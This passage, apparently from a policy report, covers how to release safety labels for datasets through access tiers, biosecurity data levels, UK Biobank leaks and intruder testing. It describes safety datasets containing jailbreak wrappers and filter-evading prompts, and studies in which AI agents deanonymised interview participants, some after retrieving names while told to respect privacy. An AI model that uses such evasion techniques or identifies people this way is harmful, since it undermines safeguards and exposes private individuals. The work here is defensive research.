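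Real examples still help. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) found that a detector trained only on synthetic notes did worse than one trained on the available real ones. Training first on synthetic notes and then on real ones worked best, raising the share of identifying characters that the detector found from 95.5% to 97.5% and cutting the amount missed by almost half. Leaving out deliberately difficult cases lowered precision on independently written clinical documents from 86% to 82%. OpenAI (2026) also trained its Privacy Filter on a mix of public data and synthetic examples.

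*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* warns that a detector's score will be too high if it is tested on synthetic text that lacks the jargon, mistakes and ambiguity of real text. In a math lesson, for instance, a string of digits may be either an answer or a phone number. For *PIIBench*, Jha (2026) merged ten public datasets, some of them synthetic, partly because detectors built for one kind of text often fail on another.

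A team that wants to share training data for a detector can publish a large synthetic corpus with all its labels and keep a small set of real documents private for the last stage of training and the final test.

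## Restricting who can see the labels

Keeping real documents private protects the people in them but leaves other research groups without the best test data. Tiered access is a compromise, but the releaser must decide whom to trust and notice when that decision was wrong.

### From open download to no release

| Access | What the releaser checks | Whom it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
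| Open download | Nothing | Nobody | Almost nothing to run, but the releaser can't recall copies |
| Click-through warning | That the visitor clicked "accept" | People who would have opened the file by accident | A few seconds per user |
| Request form | A name, an email address and a stated purpose | Casual visitors, simple download scripts, people unwilling to give a name | Some staff time, and a delay for users |
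| Signed agreement with a vetted institution | The applicant's identity, employer and project | Most outsiders, and insiders who fear losing their access | Legal fees, staff, weeks of waiting; people without an institution can't apply |
| Trusted research environment | All of the above, plus everything that leaves the facility | Most people who would copy the data, including approved users | Secure computers, staff to check outputs, slower research |
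| No release | Nothing | Everyone outside the team, unless someone steals or leaks the data | Nobody else can use the labels or check them for errors |

A click-through warning helps people avoid abusive text they don't want to see, and it can bind users to terms, but anyone who wants the file can still get it. A request form is the least restrictive control that lets someone refuse access. Re-LAION-5B's download page, where users are asked for an affiliation, is somewhere between the two.

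A releaser who restricts access more tightly needs to know what to ask applicants for. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose checks for biological AI tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. They sort the tools into four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at the first level. At the second, the developer checks the applicant's email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. The third level adds a video call or a government identity document, along with evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. At the fourth, the developer also asks for documents about a specific project, such as a grant, and may contact a colleague who knows about the project. For the top two levels, they suggest that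 users sign the terms instead of clicking to accept them, and that the license forbid passing the tool on.

The checks drop by one level if people use the tool through an online service instead of downloading it, because the developer can watch how they use it. The equivalent for labels is a service that returns the label for one document at a time. But people can rebuild a hidden list with enough queries, as Clayton found with BT's Cleanfeed, so the service needs to limit them.

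With a limit of 1,000 documents a day, asking about every document in the invented corpus of 100 million would take about 270 years. However, a searcher would first run a public classifier and ask only about the documents it flagged. If that classifier were as good as the worse of the two invented labels, about a million documents would remain, and asking about them would take nearly three years. If it were as good as the better label, the search would take 11 days, or about one day for someone with ten accounts. A query limit therefore protects labels best when public classifiers are poor, which is also when the labels are most worth protecting.

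Vetting takes staff time. If each check took two hours and 300 people applied in a year, the work would fill about a third of one person's working year. Carter and Butchello interviewed people who had run or considered restricted-access systems, and those at smaller organizations also mentioned hosting and legal fees. Somebody also has to keep answering requests long after the original team has moved on. Restricted access can make publishing harder too, since most scientific journals want data to be open.

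One small organization in the study held a record of which disguised genetic sequences had passed the screening that DNA manufacturers use. These results are labels that add knowledge, because reading a sequence doesn't reveal whether it would pass. The organization was considering several tiers of access, for which it would verify each applicant's identity and affiliation, ask the reason for the request, and require a signed agreement.

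### Four safety datasets from 2026

Research groups choose very different levels of access for fairly similar material. The most open of the four datasets is MSafeTemp, which was introduced in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) to train and test chatbots on harmful requests in up to 60 languages. The team took 2,700 harmful English prompts from two public collections, replaced the harmful words with blanks, and translated the result. A language model then filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms, which produced well over a million prompts. The team released all of them, including the harmful versions and a set of wrappers meant to trick a model into answering. Users only have to accept a content warning.

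I think this is defensible, because a harmful question is usually much less dangerous than its answer, and the English originals were already public. The case is weakest for prompts that name local extremist groups or use local slurs. Each prompt keeps the harm label of its English original, but Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local name can make the prompt more severe than that label suggests. They leave relabeling a sample for later. A releaser who uses the labels to decide which items to restrict should relabel a sample first.

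ChiSafe-PAS contains 1,897 Chinese prompts, many of which use slang, romanized spelling or other tricks to get past safety filters. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) offers the dataset through a request form. Applicants must promise to use it only for noncommercial research and never to train a model to be more harmful. The form doesn't let the team see what users do afterwards, so the promise mostly gives the team grounds to complain if it learns of misuse.

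It is unclear which prompts applicants receive. According to the paper's ethics section, the public release leaves out prompts that ask for specific harmful procedures, but a table caption describes the release as complete. The team labeled 844 prompts as requests a model should refuse because they seek specific harmful information. Leaving out all of these would remove more than half of the 1,544 fully labeled prompts, including every prompt about drugs. The ethics section mentions the omission in a passage about self-harm, so it may cover only the 40 such prompts in that category. Publishing the number of prompts withheld from each category would have settled the question.

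*SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) is a set of 2,332 invented messages for testing services that detect scams, gambling harm and bullying. Tuzhykov grants access on request, but the license permits any use, so anyone who receives the files may legally post them publicly. That matters little here because the messages contain no personal data, real links or working instructions. Requiring people to request access mainly helps keep the messages out of training data, since a model trained on a test can score well without being any better at the task.

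For the same reason, each SITO file contains a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that lets people detect whether the file has ended up in a training corpus. A canary string doesn't prevent copying, and anyone can delete it. If the string is published, developers can search a corpus for it to remove the file, but anyone else can run the same search to find the file. For hazardous labels, it would be safer to keep the string secret and search for it privately.

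Tuzhykov withholds the tested service's decision on each message because the vendor treats its responses as confidential. This also improves safety, since the decisions would show which scam messages the service missed. Someone with an account could recover most of the decisions by resending the messages, but the vendor might notice.

BioTIER has the strictest access rules of the four. Its 542 expert-written questions test whether chatbots refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) offer it only to organizations with a track record in AI safety research. The most permissive of the 52 models they tested answered 379 of the 398 questions that they think a model should refuse for the general public, though they didn't grade whether the answers were correct. If answers are that easy to get, much of the hazard lies in knowing which questions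 to ask. BioTIER sorts expert-chosen questions by risk, which is a good reason to restrict it more tightly than MSafeTemp, even though both are lists of questions.

### Taking one request through the Five Safes

Without a fixed set of questions, the outcome of an access request may depend on who reads it. Trusted research environments typically organize their rules under the Five Safes: people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

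Suppose Lantern has 12,000 forum posts with a health tag, and a doctoral student asks for all of them, along with their web addresses and all their other labels. The student wants to find out whether toxicity filters wrongly delete posts about depression.

Under "people", the releaser confirms that the student is enrolled and has completed training in handling confidential data. The university also signs the agreement, so the releaser can hold the university responsible after the student graduates.

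Under "projects", the releaser asks whether the purpose is legitimate and needs these labels. A project that counts wrongly deleted posts about depression needs them to identify which posts are about depression. An employer's screening service could describe its project in much the same words, so the releaser also asks who is paying for the work and who will receive the results.

Under "data", the releaser removes web addresses, phone number spans and chemistry flags from the request because the study doesn't need them. The releaser also cuts the 12,000 posts to a random sample of 2,000, which is enough to measure an error rate of around 10% to within about 1.3 percentage points, and replaces the authors' names with invented ones.

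Under "settings", the releaser considers where the student will work. Anyone who copied a sentence into a search engine might still find its author, so the student can't download the data. The student sends the filters to staff, who install them on a secure computer with no internet connection.

Under "outputs", the student asks to take away a table of error rates, 20 example posts for a paper, and a small classifier trained on the posts. The releaser approves the table after merging a row that covers only three posts with another row. The releaser keeps the example posts inside, because quoting them would expose their authors to the same kind of search. The classifier is harder to judge, because it could have memorized some of the text and people could use it to find others who disclose an illness. The releaser refuses to release it but lets the student report how well it worked.

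The answers depend on one another. If the releaser had no secure computer, it would have to remove much more from the posts, perhaps so much that the study would fail. If the student needed only the number of tagged posts per forum, the releaser could publish those counts with some noise added and skip the other checks.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how trusted research environments work for health data, such as OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. Some of these environments keep a public log of every job users run on real data. They handle statistical analysis for many researchers but haven't shown that they can support large AI training runs, which might need specially built computing clusters. The student's filters would run on an ordinary server, but a company training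 a large model on restricted labels might find no facility able to take the job.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data about viruses into tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model might learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Access | Main controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
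| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells | Managed | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which hosts a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks, alerts that draw on several institutions |
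| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as how easily a virus spreads or evades immunity, for families likely to infect humans | Approved uses only | Trusted research environment, sophisticated decoy records, checks on typing and mouse movements |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with such traits enhanced beyond known natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance | Records of where data came from, facial recognition |

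A virus's genetic sequence by itself is usually at BDL-1. The same sequence moves up to BDL-2, 3 or 4 when someone attaches a functional annotation, a label that describes what the sequence does. Cells and organisms are complicated, so it is hard to predict from a sequence alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. A functional annotation therefore adds knowledge, and the levels restrict access to it accordingly.

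The evidence comes from two AI models for biology whose developers left out viral data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its training data contained no viral proteins. Evo 2, which models genomes, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms and was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Some of the researchers who wrote the BDL paper then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses. This improved its predictions of human viral sequences it hadn't seen and of which COVID-19 virus variants would escape immunity.

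These results are good evidence that viral data gives models abilities related to viruses, and that leaving the data out of one model achieves little if other people can add it back. But the experiments concern sequences and proteins, which belong mostly to BDL-1. The three higher levels are based on the assumption that functional annotations add much more, which the experiments don't test. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses, note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and write that the system would need revision if models could generalize well enough from sequences.

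Controls on access to the labels have weaknesses. Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Institutions often resist detailed logging because of the paperwork. Alerts for unusual behavior need a good picture of normal behavior, which is mostly lacking. Reliably hiding sensitive data from a researcher who is working with it may be impossible.

Unlike the decoys that LAION removed along with illegal links, the decoy records in this proposal are traps, which security specialists call honeytokens. The data provider plants a false record that no honest user should need, such as a protein that couldn't fold, and gets an alert when someone opens it. But honest researchers may open it too, or use it in a study by mistake.

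Traps may suit some safety labels better than biological data. Someone releasing a corpus with flagged passwords could plant an invented password that opens an empty account. An honest researcher may read the password but has no reason to use it, so any login would be strong evidence of misuse. If each approved user's copy contained a different password, a login would also show whose copy had leaked.

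### Limiting the controls to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the levels only to newly created data. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif supports this limit in an article for NTI, arguing that trying to remove public data about infectious diseases would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. Yassif adds that most of the data for training future biological models doesn't exist yet. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the BDL proposal, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have the data, but nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

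This limit fits safety labels well, because a releaser can't recall a page that is already in Common Crawl but can still decide whether to publish a new label for it. Similarly, a new laboratory measurement of a virus is new data even if the virus's sequence has been public for decades. The limit also means that the BDL-1 controls would not make the sequences used in the Evo 2 experiment any harder to get.

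Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system and write specific rules for all scientists, including those in private companies. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. Some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. To avoid these problems, the proposal calls for guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. It also includes public money for a shared secure facility, because small laboratories couldn't afford their own.

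A delay of months would be especially harmful at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, points out that much of the early laboratory work on the COVID-19 virus might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using early data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

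Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The post argues that this exemption is hardest to use when it matters most, because in January 2020 a panel would have had to judge the scale of a threat that nobody yet understood.

The objection is strong against an exemption that has to wait for a committee's decision, but weaker against the tiers themselves. The first genome would have been at BDL-1, where a researcher with an account could probably have downloaded it the same day. For the higher tiers, a government could lift restrictions automatically when a country reports an outbreak of a new virus, and let the panel restore them later for data still unpublished. Either kind of exemption creates a lasting risk, because data released during an outbreak stays public afterwards and describes a virus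 already known to spread among people.

### Leaks and borrowed accounts at UK Biobank

The best-documented recent failures come from UK Biobank, which gives researchers health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers after removing their names. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data. Some of them accidentally uploaded participants' data to the code-sharing site GitHub, and UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices.

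That is about one notice for every 275 researchers. If every approved user had a one in 275 chance of leaking a dataset, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7% with 20 users, 52% with 200 and 97% with 1,000. These figures are rough, because one careless person can cause several notices and some leaks go unnoticed. A single leak can make a label file permanently public, so the number of approved users matters as well as how carefully the releaser vets each one.

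UK Biobank responded with mandatory training and automated daily scans for misplaced data, and it suspended access for a major US university. Since April 30, 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has also required researchers to run a checking tool before they post code on GitHub. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants in March 2026 that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. This is only partly reassuring, because people who identify a stranger in a dataset rarely announce it. A leak of Lantern's health tags could be worse, because the tags lead to posts that often carry the author's real name.

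A month later, someone offered UK Biobank data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), describes three listings, all linked to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers said that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and the committee believes nobody bought the data.

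UK Biobank moved most researchers onto a secure online platform in 2024, and its rules forbade them to download participants' records. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked whether the results contained records. In Five Safes terms, the "people" safeguard failed first, when someone lent or lost control of an account, and there was no check on "outputs" to limit the damage. The committee expects an output check to make such an incident impossible. The check should stop people from exporting whole tables, but a user could still photograph a screen.

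UK Biobank learned of the first listing through an email from an anonymous researcher, presumably in China. Its own monitoring hadn't caught the export. Access logs help trace a leak afterwards, but they prevent little unless a person or program monitors them.

The failure also hurt honest researchers, because UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on November 13 that the platform had been shut for about half a year. An outside security firm had by then approved the platform, and UK Biobank was waiting for the government's permission to reopen it in phases.

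### Vetting and refusals

Even if no user shares an account, vetting confirms who applicants are more reliably than what they intend to do. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* mentions that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained the data. Marshall and colleagues list intent, shared credentials and fake identities among the unsolved problems of giving verified biologists access to riskier answers. A careful liar can write a good proposal, but requiring one helps somewhat because a reviewer can later compare the stated project with what the person published.

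Reviewers who used nationality as a substitute for intent would turn away many honest researchers and still miss careless or dishonest ones from other countries. In 2025, intelligence officials expressed concern that one in five successful applications to UK Biobank came from China. The listings of April 2026 did involve Chinese hospitals, but the warning that exposed them probably did too, and many of the accidental GitHub uploads may have had nothing to do with China.

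Checks on affiliation also exclude people. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. BioTIER's requirement of a track record in AI safety has the same drawback, since a new group can't have one. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed also said that international users may distrust a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists fear losing funding or being intimidated if they reveal their research interests.

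One remedy is to have a person review unusual cases instead of rejecting them automatically. Another is to offer a query service with lighter checks, which would also help people who can't afford the computers to process a large file. An independent researcher might submit a filter to a query service for Lantern and get back the filter's error rates without seeing any posts.

The opposite failure is a reviewer who approves everyone. There is little data on how often this happens. The UK Biobank figure includes only successful applications, so we can't tell from it how many failed, and the papers on ChiSafe-PAS, SITO and BioTIER introduced those datasets too early to have much of a record of requests. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that reviewers are careless, because having to name an employer and a project may deter the worst applicants.

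A high refusal rate wouldn't prove that they are effective either. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm, and reviewers refuse half of those and 5% of everyone else. They would refuse about 55 people, only five of whom intended harm, and let the other five in. Most refusals would be false alarms, as with flags on rare documents. This is a good argument for the right of appeal that Bloomfield and colleagues want, and for limiting what even an approved user can take away.

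## Choosing a release strategy and testing it

A releaser can remove labels, make them less precise, replace the content under them or restrict access to them, and will usually combine several of these. Statistical offices compare such options on a chart, which Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, call an R-U confidentiality map. Each possible version of a release is a point on the map, with disclosure risk (R) on the vertical axis and the usefulness of the data (U) on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the highest risk the office will tolerate, and the office picks the most useful version that isn't above the line.

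One of their examples uses 64,998 records from a US housing survey. Researchers added random noise to the records, then tried to re-identify 771 unusual ones with linkage software. Noise with 23% of the data's variance left 81% of the original utility, measured by how precisely a user could estimate an average. Noise with nine times the data's variance left 10%, and the risk of re-identification had fallen only slightly. The office can use the map to decide when to stop adding noise, which for these data was at about 20% of the variance.

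A point's height depends on what the attacker already knows. In another example, the office wants to keep anyone from guessing a teacher's household income to within about $5,000. If the attacker knows the target has the highest income in the file, modest noise is enough, and the data keep 89% of their utility. If the attacker knows the target has the lowest income, no amount of noise works, because that income is $2,000 and the published figures can't go below zero. Duncan and colleagues advise offices to protect against the worst attacker they face.

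### Reading the map when the harm is misuse

Duncan and colleagues measure risk by how well someone can learn a fact about a person, but they write that R and U should fit the case at hand. For safety labels, a better measure of risk is how much a release speeds up a search for harmful items compared with the best public tools. As before, this speed-up is the lift of the new labels divided by the lift of the public ones, provided readers recognize harmful items equally fast with both.

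The scale starts at 1 because withholding the labels of a public corpus doesn't make its harmful content any harder to find. On the original map, by contrast, an office can bring the risk to zero by publishing nothing.

Speed-up, like lift, doesn't measure how harmful the material is, so the limit on speed-up has to depend on severity. The cases below use a limit of 10 for ordinary toxic text and 2 for personal data. For workable weapons instructions, the limit for an open release should be barely above 1. These limits are judgments, and a releaser should write them down before measuring anything.

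Access controls change who gets the speed-up but not its size. A file that makes a search nine times faster does so for an approved user as well as for a stranger. Separate maps for the public and for vetted users are therefore clearer, with a higher line on the map for vetted users.

### The case for open labels

The horizontal axis needs as much care as the vertical one, and advocates of open labels have thought hardest about what to put on it.

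Open labels let a small laboratory filter a corpus as well as a rich one can. They also let outsiders compare a classifier's flags with the text and find mistakes that its builders are badly placed to notice, such as flagging a minority's dialect as abuse or health advice as sexual content. Those mistakes continue until somebody makes the comparison. Published labels also let people find out that they are in a dataset and ask to be removed. Other researchers can check a claim about a filter only if they can see what it removed.

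Outside researchers have found serious problems in published datasets. Stanford's search of LAION-5B relied on safety scores that LAION had published. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, the privacy researcher Tianshi Li (2026) describes telling the company a day later that AI agents could identify some of the participants. In a closed dataset, a flaw like this might have gone unnoticed until the next, larger release.

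Auditors may want a dataset to stay available even after finding harmful content in it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) documents misogyny and pornography in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, but opposes withdrawing it. The paper argues that closing a dataset after an audit does little to fix the underlying problems, and that researchers have few similar datasets to study. It recommends a stricter license to discourage use outside research.

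Releasers also need evidence to justify restrictions. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, describe how the UK Department of Health refused to publish small counts of abortions on certain grounds. A campaign group challenged the refusal and won in 2011, largely because the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify a patient from the counts. A releaser who withholds labels because they feel dangerous also lacks evidence of the risk.

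The case for open release is very strong for toxicity labels, which are easy to recreate and often wrong. It is much weaker for an expert's notes on which instructions work, because few honest users need them and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. For annotations between these extremes, the choice depends on which needs users can still meet under each restriction.

| Restriction | Filter a corpus | Check errors and bias | Warn people affected | Reproduce results |
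|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish totals only | No | No | Only if the releaser contacts them | No |
| Publish the classifier, not the labels | Yes, for the price of running it | Yes | Yes, if someone runs it | Almost exactly |
| Coarser labels | Yes, but users lose more good text | Only errors between the broad groups | Partly | Only results that use the broad groups |
| Random extra flags | Yes, if the harm is rare | No, since most flags are false on purpose | No | Totals, roughly |
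| Synthetic replacement | Little left to filter | Only for items the tool missed | No | Mostly |
| Request or signed agreement | Approved users | Approved users, who may not include critics | Through the releaser | Approved users |
| Trusted research environment | Only through a service | Yes, on site | Through the releaser | On site |

Warning people fares worst, but the releaser can still do it. For example, a service could have people confirm their phone number by text message, then tell them whether it is in the corpus. Strangers can't use the service to rebuild the list because only the owner of a number can check it.

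### A web corpus with toxicity scores

Suppose an unreleased corpus has 50 million web pages, of which one million (2%) are toxic. At the threshold most users would choose, its toxicity score catches 90% of the toxic pages and flags 3% of the corpus, which gives a lift of 30. The best public classifier has a lift of 20 on the same pages. Publishing the scores would therefore speed up a search by a factor of 1.5, far below the limit of 10.

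About 5,000 pages abuse private individuals by name, and this category has its own label. The label flags 10,000 pages, 4,000 of them correctly, which is a lift of 4,000. Public tools reach a lift of about 100, so the speed-up is 40. That exceeds the limit for this category, which is 2 because the pages expose particular people.

The releaser should publish the scores openly, drop the separate label, and remove all 10,000 pages it flags before the first release, when there is no earlier version to compare with. These pages make up 0.02% of the corpus. The thousand pages that the label missed stay in, but nothing distinguishes them from the other toxic pages.

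The second-best option is to give the scores only to people who fill in a request form. This would inconvenience many honest users, and anyone refused could still get two-thirds of the lift from the public classifier. The form would be the better choice if most of the pages were in a language that public classifiers handle badly. With a public lift of 2, the speed-up would be 15.

### Letters whose originals are still public

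An archive has put 60,000 scanned letters online. Annotators have marked one health or family detail in each of 3,000 letters, and the releaser has made a clean version that replaces these details with invented ones. The archive won't take the originals down, so anyone can compare the two versions and find all 3,000 real details within minutes.

That is a weaker reason not to publish the clean version than it seems, because people can find most of the details without it. In the releaser's trial, a language model reads all 60,000 letters and finds 2,700 of the details, which costs $60 at a tenth of a cent per letter. Comparing the two versions would save a searcher that $60 and expose 300 more details, about 11% more than the model finds alone. Every year, 400 research groups download the originals. If three-quarters of them switched to the clean version, 300 fewer groups a year would train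 models on real people's illnesses.

The releaser should publish the clean version and keep the annotators' marks in a trusted research environment, because a public file of marks would expose any real details the annotators missed. The 300 extra details are a drawback of this choice, so the releaser should keep asking the archive to switch to the clean version too.

The runner-up removes 30,000 letters, including all 3,000 sensitive ones. Someone who compared the versions would read ten letters for each detail, instead of 20 without the release, which is a speed-up of 2. But this gives up half the collection to protect details, most of which a searcher can get for $60. It would be the better choice if the letters were in old handwriting and the model found only 600 of the details, because a plain comparison would then expose 2,400 that nobody could find cheaply.

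### A science corpus flagged for dangerous knowledge

The last corpus contains two million public papers, of which 400 describe a dangerous method that would work. Experts rated a sample, and a classifier trained on their ratings flags 40,000 papers (2%), including 360 of the 400. The best public classifier has to flag 360,000 papers (18%) to catch as many. Publishing the new classifier's flags would therefore make a search nine times faster, which is well above the limit for weapons knowledge. Publishing the experts' own ratings would help a layperson even more.

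Publishing a filtered corpus without any flags would still reveal the same 40,000 papers, because the full corpus is public and anyone could compare the two.

Suppose 12 developers are training models on scientific text and want to filter it. The releaser should give each developer the identifiers of the 40,000 papers, unsorted and without scores, under a signed agreement. The experts' ratings should stay in a trusted research environment, where developers can submit a filter and learn how much it catches. The public should get total counts and a test built on harmless proxy questions. At UK Biobank's rate of about one takedown notice for every 275 researchers, there would be a 4% chance that one of the 12 would leak the list, and anyone who found it would still have to work out which one in every 111 papers was dangerous.

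The second-best option is to share nothing and let the developers use the public classifier. The choice depends on how much text they can lose without hurting their models. If their models do as well without 18% of the papers as without 2%, nobody needs the list, and even a 4% risk is too much. The releaser can test this by asking the developers to train a small model each way.

### The motivated intruder test

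Anyone releasing a real dataset has to measure the numbers that these three cases assume. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a suitable model in its motivated intruder test for personal data. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells organizations to imagine an intruder who wants to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data, and to assess whether the intruder would succeed. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. Examples include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to prove a point.

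The current version lists AI chatbots among the intruder's tools. It also says to expect some intruders to use specialist skills or break the law if the data are valuable enough. By contrast, Tudor and colleagues summarize the 2012 version as assuming no specialist hacking skills. A lucky guess doesn't count as identification, because the intruder needs some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. The organization can run the test itself or hire outsiders. It should reassess the risk when new attacks or related datasets appear, and before giving anyone new access.

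The guidance is under review after a change in UK data law in June 2025. The ICO also consulted from August to October 2026 on a draft about research data. A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that the draft complements the general guidance and describes the limits of relying only on machine learning to remove identifiers.

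Tudor and colleagues ran such a test before the UK's statistics office published its 2011 census tables. The office had swapped some households between areas so that nobody could be sure a count of one in a table was a real local resident. Eighteen testers, nearly all of them staff, each spent about three and a half hours with 89 detailed tables for an area they knew. They had a separate laptop for searching the web and up to £50 for paid websites. They made more than 50 claims to have identified someone and rated their confidence in each.

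Testers' claims were more often correct when they were more confident, except at the highest confidence level. None of the claims made with under 20% confidence were correct, compared with 11% at 20% to 39% confidence, 38% at 40% to 59%, and 67% at 60% to 79%. Of the claims made with at least 80% confidence, only 47% were correct.

The office's minimum standard was that most claims should be wrong, and slightly more than half were. Nearly all the claims were about people the testers already knew. Only one tester started from public information and linked it to someone in the tables, and that claim was wrong.

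The pass mark was fairly lenient, since two-thirds of the claims in one of the confident groups were right. The test also had no control group. The team had planned to vary the swapping rate and give testers more than one area, but dropped both plans because the exercise was already large.

### AI agents as intruders

Agents remove most of that expense. Li used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for each publication. The agent found the correct publication for six of the 24 interviews. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identify the participant outright. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

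Li could confirm matches only by judgment, because Anthropic hadn't published the participants' names. Wen and Li (2026) solved this problem in *AgentDoxx* by writing 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the correct match for each one. Thirty people tried to tell a sample of these from real interviews and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

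The five best of 15 agent setups identified 47% to 48% of the people. As a control, Wen and Li also ran four of the models without web search. Three of them still identified 15% to 28% from memory, so attributing every success to search would overstate what it added.

Two of their other findings affect how a releaser should run such a test. After they masked all the names in a sample of interviews whose subjects agents had already identified, at least one agent still identified 85% of the people, so the test should use several models. When they told agents to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it. A releaser who grades only the final answers would underestimate the risk of identification, and has to read the search logs as well.

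### Adapting the test to labels

The test should compare searches with and without the labels to measure how much the labels help. In both conditions, testers get the corpus, a full-text search tool, an AI agent and the best public classifier. Because some people search much better than others, each tester should search one half of the corpus with labels and the other half without, in random order.

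Testers must never have to look for real abuse or real weapons instructions, so the releaser replaces the flagged material in the test copy with harmless stand-ins, such as 1,000 reviews of a board game that doesn't exist. A real classifier wouldn't flag these reviews, so the releaser has to simulate the labels. If the real labels flag 90% of harmful pages and 1% of the others, the simulated ones flag 900 of the reviews and a random 1% of everything else. The control group gets flags simulated with the public classifier's error rates. Testers can dismiss random mistakes more easily than real ones, so the releaser should place some of the false flags on reviews of real board games.

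Personal data need different stand-ins because a tester can't find traces of an invented person on the web. Staff volunteers can write letters about themselves that mention an unusual hobby where a real letter would mention an illness.

The testers then do three things:

1. They join the release with public sources and try to name the volunteers.
2. They compare the release with every earlier version and list what changed.
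3. They search freely for four hours and record each stand-in they find, with their confidence.

Suppose ten testers find 250 reviews with the labels and 200 without, a speed-up of 1.25. If the finds are independent, the margin of error runs from about 1.0 to 1.5, well below the limit of 10 for toxic text. If they find only six with the labels and four without, the speed-up is 1.5, but the margin runs from 0.4 to 5.3, so the test can't rule out a serious problem with personal data. It is therefore sensible to require that the top of the margin, not just the estimated speed-up, stay below the limit. For personal data, the release should also fail if anyone confidently and correctly names a volunteer whom the control group couldn't name.

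Agents can make many more attempts than ten people can. If 300 attempts to name a volunteer all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, and at Li's price the attempts cost at most $150. Repeated runs of one model tend to fail in the same way, so it is better to spread the attempts over several models and many volunteers.

Expert ratings need a different test, because the danger is that a layperson could use them to learn what works. Knitting patterns can safely stand in for the harmful content. The releaser collects 40 patterns, adds a mistake that ruins the garment to half of them, and asks people who can't knit to pick out the good ones. Guessing gives about 50%. If testers with an expert's notes get 95% and testers with a blurred version get 60%, the releaser can see how much the blurring protects.

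Someone may also want the flagged text to train a harmful model, and search tests don't measure this risk. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which released a corpus of posts from a social network for AI agents, trained models on the posts and, as a control, on an equal amount of text from Reddit. It found a similar loss of general ability in both cases and concluded that the release added little risk. The comparison with Reddit is a good idea, but a loss of general ability is only indirect evidence of how well the posts would teach a model to deceive.

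### When a release goes wrong

A test can miss a problem, and the ICO warns that public data are almost impossible to retract. Duke University's DukeMTMC dataset, made from surveillance video of people on campus who hadn't consented, went offline on June 2, 2019. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that people could still download copies the following year and were publishing papers based on them. *Multimodal datasets* reports that published papers used DukeMTMC and two other image datasets hundreds of times in the months after they were withdrawn.

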